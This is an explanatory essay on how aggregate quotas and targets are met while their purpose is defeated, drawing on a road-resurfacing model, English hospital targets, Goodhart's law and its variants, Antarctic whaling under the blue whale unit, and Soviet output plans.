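# How aggregate quotas and targets are gamed by shifting what they do not measure

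## What it means to meet a total and defeat its purpose

An aggregate target is a total or average that someone requires, or sets as a ceiling, without fixing what goes into it. Ministries set such targets for operations performed and pupils passed, regulators for fish landed or gas emitted, and engineers for the average error of a program. A target's purpose is the outcome its setter wants, which is nearly always something other than the figure itself. A health ministry that demands a certain number of operations a year, for example, wants patients to get better. The number of operations is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for that purpose.

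A total does not fix its make-up, so the people who have to reach it can vary the mix. This is usually harmless, and it is often the reason for setting a total at all. But some changes to the mix alter how well the result serves the purpose while keeping the total on target. Such a change is an unmeasured redistribution, in which effort, money or harm moves from one place to another without showing up in the total.

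### A hundred kilometres of road

Suppose, for example, that a council must resurface 100 km of road this year on a budget of 150 units. Its busy roads cost 3 units per km to resurface and carry 10,000 cars a day, while its quiet roads cost 1 unit per km and carry 500. If the ministry that set the target wants as much traffic as possible to run on good surfaces, a fair score is the number of car-kilometres a day on the resurfaced roads, calculated by multiplying the length of each stretch by the number of cars that use it daily and adding the results.

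If the council resurfaces only quiet roads, it reaches 100 km at a cost of 100, keeps a third of its budget, and serves 100 × 500 = 50,000 car-km a day. If it resurfaces 25 km of busy road and 75 km of quiet road, it spends 75 + 75 = 150, again reaches 100 km, and serves 250,000 + 37,500 = 287,500 car-km a day. An inspector who measured only length would pass both plans. Two further plans show how weakly the length resurfaced is related to the traffic served.

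| Busy km | Quiet km | Cost | Total km | Car-km a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50,000 |
| 25 | 75 | 150 | 100 | 287,500 |
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 75,000 |
| 50 | 0 | 150 | 50 | 500,000 |

A council that spends its whole budget on quiet roads beats the target by half but serves about a quarter of the traffic the mixed plan does. Spending it all on busy roads misses the target by half but serves ten times as much traffic as the all-quiet plan.

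With the all-quiet plan, the council may still have done well if the ministry's real concern was to keep outlying villages within reach. Whether a redistribution does harm depends on the target's purpose, which is often vague or disputed. When the purpose is unsettled, nobody can say for certain that meeting the target has defeated it. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of education, from which people want job skills, curiosity, informed citizens and satisfying lives, often without discussing how these goals conflict.

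### Three ways a total misleads

An omitted attribute is something that matters to the purpose but is not counted in the figure. For example, a hospital can shorten the wait for first appointments by cancelling follow-ups. A wrong exchange rate is a weight in the total that trades one component for another at a rate the purpose would not justify. Under the blue whale unit, for instance, Antarctic whalers could fill a single catch limit with several species at fixed ratios. A hidden distribution is a difference between people, places or cases that disappears into an average. Ambulances can reach more patients on time overall while rural patients wait longer.

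The two health examples come from England in the early 2000s, where the government published annual "star ratings" of health service organisations, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers of poorly rated organisations risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collected evidence on how hospitals and ambulance services responded. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target. Clinical incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. The evidence on ambulances is weaker, consisting of strong allegations that some services met their target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes by moving depots from the countryside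 into towns.

The three faults overlap. In the road example, traffic can be called an omitted attribute, since the ministry counts only length. The same fault can be called a wrong exchange rate, since the total counts a kilometre of busy road the same as a kilometre of quiet road, even though the busy road carries twenty times the traffic. An omitted attribute is in effect a component with a weight of zero. Manheim makes this point about schools: if reading and arithmetic each make up half of the measured result, science, art and physical education make up 0 per cent of it.

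These faults are still worth distinguishing because fixing them takes different information. If a ministry's target leaves out an attribute, the ministry needs a new measurement. If the target uses the wrong exchange rate between the things it counts, the ministry may already have every measurement it needs but have combined them badly. If the total hides how results are distributed, the ministry may only need to break down the same data by group.

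### Falsification, relabelling and the wrong number

Redistribution differs from falsification, which is reporting an untrue figure. The eye hospital really did see new patients sooner. The English ambulance services, however, also provide a clear case of falsification. An inspectorate found evidence that a third of them had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. When staff record times honestly, the number of responses declines unevenly as the minutes go by. In the suspect services it jumped at eight minutes, which strongly implied that someone had reclassified calls that took between eight and nine minutes and so hidden that those patients had waited too long.

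An auditor with access to the original records can in principle catch a false figure. But if the council chooses only quiet roads for its 100 km, the auditor will correctly confirm that it resurfaced that distance.

Relabelling lies between the two. English hospitals had to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and some responded by putting trolleys into hallways and calling them beds. This changed the patients' category without moving effort or harm from one group of patients to another. The staff did not necessarily state anything false, if "bed" is defined loosely enough. Definitions can be very loose. Bevan and Hood report that some ambulance services logged under 10 per cent of emergency calls as life-threatening, while others logged over 50 per cent.

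Some cases are hard to classify as either relabelling or redistributing harm. Hospitals had to deal with patients in their emergency departments within four hours, and some kept arrivals waiting outside in ambulances until staff were confident of meeting the limit. This was relabelling in that patients still waited, but the time outside did not count towards the limit. Because an ambulance waiting outside a hospital cannot answer another call, the practice may also have redistributed harm by delaying help for seriously ill people elsewhere.

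A target can also be the wrong number. Suppose the council spends its whole budget as well as it can. Each extra kilometre of target between 50 and 150 km then forces it to resurface half a kilometre less busy road and one and a half kilometres more quiet road, a net loss of 4,250 car-km a day. On that reckoning, 100 km is too high for a budget of 150. Lowering the target would not fix the mix of roads, though. With a target of 50 km, the council could resurface only busy road and serve 500,000 car-km a day, or only quiet road and serve 25,000. The mix is at fault if the purpose suffers when the mix changes at a constant total, and the level is at fault if the purpose suffers when the total changes at a constant mix.

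Bevan and Hood list four situations that may lie behind a reported success. Performance may be good, including where it is not measured. The organisation may have done well on what is measured at the expense of what is not. It may have met the target in ways that conflict with the target's purpose. Or it may have missed the target and manipulated the data. A central controller who does not know how honest the organisations are, or how closely they share the goal, cannot tell from the reported figure which of the four has occurred.

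### Why people set totals anyway

There are still good reasons to govern by totals. A total is easy to check with a measuring wheel, a set of scales or a count at the end of the year. It also leaves choices to the people who know local costs. If two quiet roads carry the same traffic but one sits on soft ground that doubles the price of the work, the council's engineers know this and the ministry does not. Under a total of 100 km, the engineers can pick the cheaper road without making anyone worse off. Tradable emission limits work the same way, in that the regulator caps the total and leaves firms to find out who can cut most cheaply.

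The obvious alternative is to set a separate limit for each component, group or case. The ministry could require at least 25 km of busy road and 75 km of quiet road. It would then have to classify every road in the country, check each class, and know in advance that 25 and 75 were the right numbers for this council and this budget. Manheim warns of a similar problem in schools. Rewarding teachers for hours in the classroom may discourage them from planning lessons, but a rule that lists planning and every other useful activity takes away their freedom to choose what helps their own pupils most.

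Bevan and Hood go further and treat indirect control of this kind as necessary in any complex system. The English record gives them some support. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost no one in England was recorded as having waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent of those waiting in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. It is unclear how much of the improvement was real. Officially, 96 per cent of emergency patients got through the department within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey reported that they had.

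Using a total assumes that the measured part can stand for the whole and that the distribution of performance does not matter. Bevan and Hood state this assumption and then attack it. Where it holds, the freedom to vary the mix does no harm.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of the problem concerns money. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for monetary aggregates, which are totals of cash and various bank deposits. They wanted to control inflation, and the aggregate was what they thought they could manage. Each country tended to pick the aggregate whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was especially bad for the aggregate the authorities had picked.

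Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, drew the general lesson at a conference in Sydney that year. His law was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". His paper *Problems of Monetary Management*, reprinted in his 1984 book *Monetary Theory and Practice*, places the law in the context of the new approach to monetary control that Britain had adopted in 1971. In a later account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalled that he had meant the sentence as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had only limited observation to support it.

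In the British episode, the make-up of the total had changed. The 1971 reform removed ceilings on bank lending and let banks compete for deposits. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank of England article, compared the predictions of earlier equations with what then happened. The narrow aggregate, M1, mostly behaved as expected. The broad one, M3, which included many more interest-bearing deposits, grew persistently faster than predicted. This was partly because banks now sometimes paid more interest on deposits than they charged on loans, so a company could profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Officials called this the merry-go-round. It increased M3 without any matching change in what people produced or bought. The companies did it to earn the interest margin, not because they objected to monetary policy.

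Campbell's law came from the evaluation of social programmes. Campbell (1979), in *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He thought of these as two laws. Police who fail to record complaints they cannot solve corrupt the indicator, which is falsification. Employment office staff who concentrate on the easiest cases, because they are under pressure to place as many people as possible, report a true count but corrupt the process. This is redistribution, in which the people who most need help go without it.

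The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern 1997), a paper on audit in British universities. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student.

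Strathern's sentence does not quite fit the road example. After the ministry makes kilometres a target, the total still measures road length accurately, but we can no longer infer from it how much traffic the roads serve. Goodhart's wording comes closer because it describes a regularity that collapses.

### Four ways for a proxy and a goal to part

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) try to define Goodhart's law precisely. They imagine a regulator who wants a high value of a goal, G, but does not know enough to act on it directly and so uses a metric, M. The regulator picks a threshold, c, and permits any state of the world in which M is at least c. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between the goal and the metric.

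The road example fits this frame fairly well. A state is a plan with b km of busy road and q km of quiet road. The metric is M = b + q, the threshold is 100, and the goal is G = 10,000b + 500q. The budget adds the condition 3b + q ≤ 150. The plans that satisfy both conditions form a triangle with corners at 100 km of quiet road, 150 km of quiet road, and 25 km of busy road with 75 km of quiet road. G ranges from 50,000 to 287,500 across that triangle, and the threshold does not favor the plans with higher G.

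Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms.

In the **regressional** case, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. Manheim gives the example elsewhere that height goes with skill at basketball, but the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest. Suppose the ministry moves next year's road money to the councils credited with the most kilometres. This will tend to favour councils that happen to have many quiet roads, so the national total will shift towards quiet roads even if no council changes its habits.

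In the **extremal** case, selecting for the metric leads to conditions where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. In the road example, suppose past plans always had one busy kilometre in four, so that each kilometre served an average of 2,875 car-km a day. A planner might then expect a target of 150 km to serve 431,250 car-km a day. But the council can afford only quiet roads at that target, and they will serve 75,000 car-km a day.

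In the causal case, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who drills pupils in test-taking raises their marks on two tests and weakens the connection between those marks. Similarly, if road engineers used to resurface wherever heavy traffic had worn out the surface, the length they resurfaced depended on traffic, and a ministry that orders a set length breaks that connection.

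In an **adversarial** collapse, the cause is another agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a story, possibly untrue, that the British in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In the simplest model, the agent adds the regulator's metric to its existing goal. For example, a council that wants to save money and also earns a bonus for kilometres will pick quiet roads.

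Redistribution can fall under any of Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants, because the variants classify failures by how the link between measure and goal breaks and who breaks it, whereas redistribution describes what happens inside the total. Manheim and Garrabrant also say that the variants often occur together, and that an adversarial agent may work through any of the other mechanisms. A council that responds to a bonus by choosing only quiet roads is adversarial in their sense, and may also be pushing the mix of roads to an extreme. The four variants do not fully explain how bad the damage gets. In some models, steady optimisation of a partial measure provably depletes whatever the measure leaves out.

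Redistribution also needs no bad intent. The regressional, extremal and causal variants can arise with a single actor who sincerely wants the goal. Manheim observes that employees circumvent the intent of a metric "intentionally or unintentionally". Bevan and Hood sort health service providers into saints, honest triers, reactive gamers and rational maniacs, and expect gaming only from the last two groups. That may be right for gaming, which they define as subversion, but it is too narrow for redistribution. An official who accepts the cheapest tender for each kilometre, and never sees a traffic count, will produce the all-quiet plan in good faith. Even the adversarial variant requires only that the agent's goals differ from the regulator's, as when a council wants to save some money.

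## Antarctic whaling under a single catch limit for all species

From 1946 to 1972, governments set a single catch limit for four whale species hunted from factory ships in the Antarctic. In most seasons they set the limit in blue whale units, each equal to one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Over those 26 seasons the fleets moved from blue whales to fin whales and then to sei whales. A wrong exchange rate between species partly explains this shift, but whalers had also killed most of the blue whales before the limit existed, and the limit was too high.

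### An agreement about oil

Antarctic whaling grew quickly after 1925, when the first factory ship with a stern ramp let crews haul whales on board and process them at sea. Each factory ship worked with several catchers, fast boats that carried a harpoon gun. In the 1930/31 season the industry killed about 40,000 whales in the Antarctic and produced more oil than soap and margarine makers would buy, and the price of the oil roughly halved.

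The companies, most of them Norwegian or British, agreed in 1932 to produce less oil. Holt's *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* traces the blue whale unit to these talks. The British companies wanted quotas in whales rather than barrels, to give each company a reason to extract all the oil from every carcass. The negotiators assumed that a blue whale gave 110 barrels of oil and worked out equivalents for the other species. Their agreements allowed 18,584 units for 1932/33 and 17,074 for 1933/34.

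The exchange rate between whale species was about right for supporting the price of oil. A fin whale gave roughly half as much oil as a blue, and companies with that aim did not need to care which species the oil came from.

The second agreement collapsed when Unilever, a major producer that also dominated the market, stopped cooperating. German and Japanese fleets then entered the Antarctic. At a 1938 conference in Oslo, the United States proposed dividing the ocean into sectors with separate catch limits. According to Holt, Norway bitterly opposed limits by sector and species.

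Allied governments revived the unit in 1944, when they met to plan post-war whaling. Most of the factory ships had been sunk, so a low limit would hurt few companies. *International Management of Whales and Whaling* (Gambell, 1993), a history by an official of the International Whaling Commission, says that the governments chose the unit to keep the system simple and to avoid favouring any company or nation. They agreed on 16,000 units, which Gambell puts at about two-thirds of the average pre-war catch, and this became the limit for 1946/47.

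The figure of 16,000 had little scientific basis. The United States had proposed 15,000, Norway 16,000 and Britain 20,000. Holt reports that the three delegations' senior scientists defended the figure by arguing that it would halve the 1937/38 catch, that whales had probably increased during the war, and that a catch of that size was presumably sustainable, although nobody knew how many whales there were. They also thought it important to spare the blue whale, but a limit in blue whale units was poorly suited to doing so.

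During the war the British government had considered a simpler limit of 20,000 whales of any species. A blue whale would have counted the same as a fin whale while giving twice the oil, so Holt thinks whalers would have killed even more blue whales.

A 1946 convention set up the International Whaling Commission to conserve whale stocks and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry", and the commission kept the blue whale unit.

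### What 16,000 units could contain

If the fleets catch *b* blue, *f* fin, *h* humpback and *s* sei whales in a season, they stay within the limit as long as

*b* + *f*/2 + *h*/2.5 + *s*/6 ≤ 16,000.

Whalers could fill the limit with 16,000 blue whales, 32,000 fin whales, 40,000 humpbacks, 96,000 sei whales or an equivalent mixture. These catches would yield about the same amount of oil but affect the whale populations very differently. A blue whale population that loses more animals each year than it can replace will shrink, however many fin whales are left alone. To serve conservation, the exchange rate between species would have had to reflect how many whales of each species remained and change as those numbers changed, but the ratios stayed fixed.

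The limit also excluded sperm whales, minke whales (the smallest of the group that includes blue and fin whales), and any whales brought to shore stations. A pygmy blue whale counted as a full unit, the same as a larger blue whale, although it gave much less oil.

### Why crews took every blue whale they could

Suppose a catcher boat's crew sights a blue whale and a fin whale in January 1950, when the season was open for both. If the two chases take about the same time, the crew gets one unit for catching the blue whale but only half a unit for the fin whale.

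All the fleets shared one catch limit. Each expedition reported its catch weekly to a bureau in Norway, which worked out when the total would reach the limit and closed the season for everyone. Each expedition's time was limited, so it did best to take as many blue whale units as it could each day before the season closed. It gained nothing by sparing a blue whale, because a rival might shoot the whale the next morning and any unused part of the limit was open to all the fleets.

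Gunners' pay also favored large whales. Under an early scale that Holt gives, a gunner earned 80 Norwegian kroner for a blue whale, 50 for a fin whale and 25 to 35 for a humpback. A 1931 international convention required that pay depend more on the size and value of whales than on their number. Gambell explains that this rule was meant to protect young animals. It also gave gunners another reason to prefer the largest species.

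This reasoning holds however few blue whales are left. Let *B* and *F* be the numbers of blue and fin whales that a catcher kills on an average day, and let *c* be its daily cost, measured in units. A fleet that hunts only blue whales stops sailing once *B* falls below *c*, because it no longer covers its costs, but a fleet that hunts both species continues as long as *B* + *F*/2 is greater than *c*. If fin whales alone cover the cost, the fleet will keep sailing, and shooting any blue whale it meets, even when *B* is close to zero.

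The Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics No. L* (1963) shows that a catcher killed on average 0.84 blue whales a day in 1930/31, and 0.11 blue whales and 1.70 fin whales a day in 1955/56. With other species included, the 1955/56 catch came to about one blue whale unit a day, of which blue whales supplied only a ninth. The blue whale figure was lower partly because the season for blue whales was by then shorter than the season for fins, but even while both seasons were open a catcher took only about 0.19 blue whales a day. A fleet probably could not have stayed in business on blue whales alone.

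Leaper and Miller (2011), in *Management of Antarctic baleen whales amid past exploitation*, argue that the unit let whalers go on killing depleted species that were too scarce to support a hunt of their own. The same thing can happen without such a unit. Branch, Lobo and Purcell, in *Opportunistic exploitation*, describe it as a general route to extinction in fishing, hunting and logging, in which people make a valuable species rare and then keep taking what is left while living on more common ones. The unit was at fault because it did nothing to stop this.

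### The catches, season by season

The table gives the catches of the factory-ship fleets. It leaves out shore stations and the seasons from 1940/41 to 1945/46, which the war disrupted. The figures up to 1961/62 come from the 1963 volume, and the later ones from the committee's *International Whaling Statistics LXVIII* (1971) and *International Whaling Statistics LXX* (1972). The last column gives each season's catch in units.

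| Season | Blue | Fin | Humpback | Sei | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932/33 | 18,624 | 4,441 | 159 | 0 | 20,908 |
| 1933/34 | 16,813 | 5,472 | 780 | 0 | 19,861 |
| 1934/35 | 15,944 | 11,664 | 1,928 | 141 | 22,571 |
| 1935/36 | 16,510 | 9,177 | 3,121 | 2 | 22,347 |
| 1936/37 | 14,183 | 13,302 | 4,460 | 19 | 22,621 |
| 1937/38 | 14,826 | 26,457 | 2,039 | 6 | 28,871 |
| 1938/39 | 13,849 | 19,477 | 883 | 3 | 23,941 |
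| 1939/40 | 11,392 | 17,757 | 2 | 1 | 20,271 |
| 1946/47 | 8,865 | 12,877 | 1 | 2 | 15,304 |
| 1947/48 | 6,862 | 18,999 | 2 | 12 | 16,364 |
| 1948/49 | 7,399 | 17,201 | 13 | 16 | 16,007 |
| 1949/50 | 6,168 | 18,061 | 2,117 | 101 | 16,062 |
| 1950/51 | 6,966 | 17,474 | 1,630 | 367 | 16,416 |
| 1951/52 | 5,124 | 20,520 | 1,546 | 32 | 16,008 |
| 1952/53 | 3,866 | 21,197 | 954 | 123 | 14,867 |
| 1953/54 | 2,684 | 24,986 | 594 | 251 | 15,456 |
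| 1954/55 | 2,163 | 25,878 | 493 | 146 | 15,324 |
| 1955/56 | 1,611 | 25,289 | 1,432 | 276 | 14,874 |
| 1956/57 | 1,505 | 25,700 | 679 | 712 | 14,745 |
| 1957/58 | 1,684 | 25,222 | 396 | 2,385 | 14,851 |
| 1958/59 | 1,191 | 25,837 | 2,394 | 1,402 | 15,301 |
| 1959/60 | 1,230 | 26,415 | 1,338 | 3,234 | 15,512 |
| 1960/61 | 1,740 | 27,374 | 718 | 4,310 | 16,433 |
| 1961/62 | 1,118 | 26,438 | 309 | 4,749 | 15,253 |
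| 1962/63 | 947 | 18,668 | 270 | 5,503 | 11,306 |
| 1963/64 | 112 | 13,870 | 2 | 8,286 | 8,429 |
| 1964/65 | 20 | 7,308 | 0 | 19,874 | 6,986 |
| 1965/66 | 1 | 2,318 | 1 | 17,583 | 4,091 |
| 1966/67 | 4 | 2,893 | 0 | 12,368 | 3,512 |
| 1967/68 | 0 | 2,155 | 0 | 10,357 | 2,804 |
| 1968/69 | 0 | 3,020 | 0 | 5,776 | 2,473 |
| 1969/70 | 0 | 3,002 | 0 | 5,857 | 2,477 |
| 1970/71 | 0 | 2,890 | 0 | 6,153 | 2,471 |
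| 1971/72 | 0 | 2,683 | 3 | 5,456 | 2,251 |

From 1946/47 to 1961/62, the total catch stayed between about 14,700 and 16,400 units, so the industry would have looked stable to an official who watched only that figure. Over the same period, blue whales fell from 58 per cent of the total to 7 per cent.

Blue whales did decline, but their falling share of the catch exaggerates how much. They are most common in the Antarctic from October to December, and the season's opening date moved later over the years, partly because whales caught later are fatter and partly to spare blue whales. The committee therefore warned against using the share of blue whales in the catch to measure how many there were. February catches give a fairer comparison, since the season was open for both species in that month throughout. Blue whales made up 24 per cent of all whales killed in February 1939 and 7 per cent in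 February 1962.

The blue whale catch rose from 1,230 to 1,740 in 1960/61, but this apparent recovery is also misleading. About 1,100 of the 1,740 were caught between 40 and 50 degrees south, and they were shorter than usual. Many of them were probably pygmy blue whales, which are smaller and feed further north than the large kind. South of 50 degrees, the catch fell from about 1,000 to about 600.

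The effect of the common limit was clearest in fin whales. For every blue whale the fleets could no longer find, they could catch two fin whales instead. The annual catch of fin whales doubled between 1946/47 and 1954/55, although the total catch in blue whale units stayed the same. It peaked at a record high in 1960/61, then fell by more than 90% within five years.

The fleets then turned to sei whales. Between 1962/63 and 1964/65, the catch measured in units fell by 38 per cent, but the number of whales caught rose from about 25,400 to about 27,200. This was because most of them were now sei whales, six of which counted as one unit.

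### The unit or the level of the limit

Whalers did much of the damage before any government set a single catch limit for all species. In a 2016 lecture, the biologist Phillip Clapham said that whalers had all but wiped out the humpbacks around the island of South Georgia by 1915, and that the blue whales there had crashed by 1936. Clark and Lamberson (1982), in *An economic history and analysis of pelagic whaling*, trace the depletion of whale stocks to the great expansion of whaling after factory ships arrived in the 1920s.

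The committee's totals, which include shore stations, support this for blue whales. Whalers reported killing roughly 307,000 of them in the Antarctic from 1919/20 onwards, 80 per cent before the 1946/47 season. By contrast, they killed most of the fin whales, about 68 per cent, under the governments' limit. The blue whales killed after 1946 still mattered a great deal because their population was already small.

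Many of the later deaths occurred because the total limit was too high. A limit that the fleets cannot reach does not protect any species, whatever units it is in. Gambell writes that the whaling countries insisted on a limit far above what the stocks could sustain, and lowering it took a three-quarters majority. A country that disliked the result could lodge an objection and ignore it. The commission suspended the limit altogether for 1960/61 and 1961/62. In the second of these seasons, the five whaling nations set themselves ceilings totaling 17,780 units and caught about 2,500 fewer. The commission then restored a limit of 15,000 units for 1962/63, and the fleets caught 11,306. They fell short again in each of the next three seasons.

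A simple calculation helps to separate the effect of the limit's level from the effect of counting all species together. If the commission had set a separate limit for each species in 1947, equal to its 1946/47 catch, the total would have stayed at about its old level, but whalers could not have replaced blue whales with fin whales. Over the next 15 seasons, the separate limits would have allowed a catch of about 193,000 fin whales, while the fleets actually killed about 347,000. The limits would not have saved any blue whales, because the fleets never again caught as many as the 8,865 they took in 1946/47. To help blue whales, the commission would have needed a much lower limit for that species.

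If the commission had instead kept the unit and halved the total, the season would have been much shorter, and the fleets would probably have killed roughly half as many blue whales in the early years, when thousands remained. They could have taken at most 16,000 fin whales in a season. By this rough estimate, the level of the limit caused more of the post-war harm to blue whales than the unit did, but the unit caused a large part of the harm to fin whales. Neither calculation allows for how the populations would have grown or how the companies would have changed their plans.

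The limit was poor, but it seems to have slowed the decline in whales considerably. In 1955/56 the fleets had 257 catchers, which each took about one unit a day in a season of 58 days. If they had kept up that rate for 121 days, the length of the 1946/47 season, they would have killed about 31,000 units, twice their actual catch. That estimate is probably too high, since catches would have fallen as whales grew scarcer.

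There is some evidence from the later 1960s that the unit does less damage once the total is low enough. In 1966 the commission decided to keep the catch below the combined sustainable yield of fin and sei whales. *International Whaling Statistics LXIV* (1969) gives this policy as the reason for the 1968/69 limit of 3,200 units. From 1968/69 to 1971/72 the fleets took about 2,700 to 3,000 fin whales and 5,500 to 6,200 sei whales a season, with little sign of a shift between them. Four seasons are too few to be sure, and the rule still allowed the fleets to take too many of one species. If the stocks could bear a yearly catch of 2,000 fin whales and 6,000 sei whales, the combined limit would be 2,000 units, which the fleets could legally fill with 4,000 fin whales. In 1971/72 the fleets also took 3,021 minke whales, which did not count towards the limit, and one Japanese expedition hunted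 only minke whales.

### The race for shares and the rules for humpbacks

The convention barred the commission from dividing its limit among countries or ships, so each fleet raced to catch as much as it could before the season closed. Between 1946/47 and 1955/56 the number of catcher boats rose from 129 to 257, their engines became much more powerful, and the season shrank from 121 days to 58. Gambell calls this the "Whaling Olympics". The race wasted money, and companies that had paid for the boats had good reason to resist a lower limit.

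The whaling nations ended their race for the shared catch limit in 1962 by agreeing on fixed national percentages. The catch of fin whales then fell from 18,668 to 2,318 in three seasons, so the race cannot have been the only problem. National shares also left whalers with a reason to shoot blue whales. One blue whale counted as much against a country's share as two fin whales and gave about as much oil, but took one chase instead of two.

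The race would, however, have undermined any attempt to correct the exchange rate. Suppose the commission had counted a blue whale as ten units. Under a common limit, a crew that shot one would have kept all the oil, while other fleets would have borne most of the loss of quota. Counting blue whales as more units could have worked only if each country or company had its own quota.

Enforcement was also weak. The inspectors on each factory ship worked for the government whose flag it flew, and international inspection began only when Antarctic whaling was nearly over. But the catches the fleets openly reported are large enough to account for most of the decline in blue and fin whales.

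Humpbacks show that separate limits can fail too. The whaling nations banned humpback hunting in the Antarctic in 1938. When they reopened it in 1949/50, they allowed 1,250 a season, separate from the limit in units. The fleets took 2,117 in the first season and exceeded the limit in the next two as well. From 1953/54 the commission instead opened the hunt for four days a year, with no limit on the number of whales. In 1958/59 the fleets killed 2,394 humpbacks in those four days. Three years later they found only 309. According to Leaper and Miller, Soviet whalers also illegally killed tens of thousands of humpbacks that the official figures leave out.

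Blue whales also had some separate protection. From 1953/54 their season opened later than the fin whale season, and by 1955/56 it lasted only 33 days. When it was extended from 44 days in 1958/59 to 67 the following season, the blue whale catch rose by only 39. By then there were probably too few blue whales for the season's length to make much difference.

### Separate limits, and what came back

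In 1961 the commission asked Holt and two other experts on population dynamics, none of them from a country with factory ships in the Antarctic, to work out what catches the stocks could bear. Following their advice, the commission gave humpbacks complete protection south of the equator in 1963 and protected blue whales in most of the Antarctic. Protection for blue whales covered the whole Southern Hemisphere from 1967.

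Scientists and some governments tried repeatedly to replace the blue whale unit with limits by species, but the commission agreed to drop it only in 1971. Limits by species began in the 1972/73 season, and the commission could then set the limit for one species at zero without changing the others.

Whalers can fill even a single-species limit from one local population. In 1975 the commission therefore adopted a procedure for managing each stock separately. It protected any stock that it believed had fallen below 54 per cent of its original size, and set catches for the others according to the yield they could sustain. By 1979/80 the rules allowed factory ships to hunt only minke whales. According to the text reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission, they capped the Southern Hemisphere catch at 8,102 minke whales and set a further limit for each of six areas. The area limits prevented a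 fleet from taking its whole catch from one area, and the combined catch from all areas still could not exceed the total for the species.

The new procedure required far better information than the old one. To set a limit for a stock, scientists had to know its original size, its present size, and its birth and death rates. Leaper and Miller conclude that scientists could not estimate these precisely enough, and that over ten years the procedure almost completely failed to protect whales from overexploitation. In 1982 the commission agreed to set all commercial catch limits to zero, starting in the 1985/86 season.

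The species have recovered to very different degrees. The International Union for Conservation of Nature classes humpbacks as of least concern, fin whales as vulnerable and Antarctic blue whales as critically endangered. Savoca (2024), in *Whales are recovering from near extinction*, writes that whaling reduced Antarctic blue whales by more than 99 per cent and that they are still struggling to recover.

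## Soviet output plans, in factories and on whaling ships

Soviet whalers in the Antarctic worked under a catch limit that the International Whaling Commission set in blue whale units and a production target that a ministry in Moscow set in tonnes. Crews had to reach the target to earn their bonuses, and they killed calves, nursing mothers and protected species to do so. The target was part of the same national plan that covered steel and shoe factories, whose managers often fulfilled it with goods that were heavier, more expensive or easier to make than the ones their customers needed.

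### What gross output rewarded

From about 1930, planners in Moscow set production targets for whole industries, and ministries divided these among factories and farms. The most important target was usually gross output, the total a factory made in a month or year, measured by weight, number of items or value in roubles at fixed prices. Managers who exceeded this target earned bonuses that sometimes equalled their basic salaries, whether or not the factory had covered its costs.

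A target in tonnes favours heavy goods. Suppose a rolling mill has 1,200 hours of machine time a month and a target of 1,200 tonnes. It can roll a tonne of 2 mm steel sheet in an hour, or a tonne of 1 mm sheet in an hour and a half. A tonne of the thick sheet covers about 64 square metres and a tonne of the thin sheet about 127. If the mill rolls only thick sheet, it meets its target and produces 76,800 square metres. If it rolls only thin sheet, it produces 800 tonnes, or 101,600 square metres, which is about a third more sheet from a third less steel. But the mill then misses its target and the manager loses his bonus.

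According to Alec Nove, an economist who specialised in the Soviet system, Soviet sheet steel was notoriously heavy and thick because planners set output targets by weight. One maker of chemical equipment avoided switching to better models because they weighed less than the old ones. Transport firms with targets in tonne-kilometres could best meet them by carrying heavy loads over long distances.

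When planners counted items instead, factories had reason to make small goods. One shoe factory made 100,000 pairs of boys' shoes rather than the men's shoes in a range of sizes that people needed more, because it could cut more pairs from its leather ration. Its count was accurate, but another factory, which Meyer Kron described in his memoirs, falsified its output by labelling cut but unassembled leather as complete shoes. Soviet officials called such falsification *pripiski*.

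A target in roubles favours the use of expensive materials. Suppose a workshop sews 1,000 coats a month and adds 10 roubles' worth of work to each. Its gross output is 30,000 roubles if the cloth for each coat costs 20 roubles, and 70,000 roubles if the cloth costs 60, although the tailors do the same work. The textile mill also counts the cloth in its own output, so the national total includes it twice.

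Plans usually listed particular products as well as a total. But a factory loses time whenever it changes over to another size or thickness, so a manager who was short of his total had good reason to make the easy products first and leave the rest of the order. According to a declassified CIA report on centrally planned economies, official growth figures gave the impression that countries generally fulfilled their plans, but analysts who compared the output of individual products with the plan concluded that the countries could not possibly have done so. Double counting was one reason for the gap, so managers' choices of what to make do not explain all of it.

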